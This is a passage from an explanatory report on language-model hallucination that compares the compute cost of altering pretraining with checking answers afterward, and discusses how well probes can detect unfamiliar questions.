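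Whether it takes less computation to change pretraining or to check answers afterward depends on how many questions the model will answer. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one, so adding 10% to the computation for a pretraining run of 10 trillion tokens would be equivalent to generating 3 trillion tokens. Checking each answer against nine more of 100 tokens each uses 900 tokens per question, so the change to pretraining would take less computation after about 3.3 billion questions. A service that handles 100 million questions a day would reach that number in about a month. The number would be much higher if the alternative were a probe, which adds almost no computation per question, or if the change to pretraining were Self-Improving Pretraining, whose judge is many times larger than the model it trains and would add far more than 10%.

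No change to the training text or the objective can supply facts newer than the corpus, so developers need retrieval or a store of facts that someone keeps up to date. Pretraining still affects how well detection works, because a probe can only distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones if the model's activity differs between them, and that difference comes largely from pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues saw such a difference in their biography experiments, though they suspected that it would shrink as a network stored more facts.
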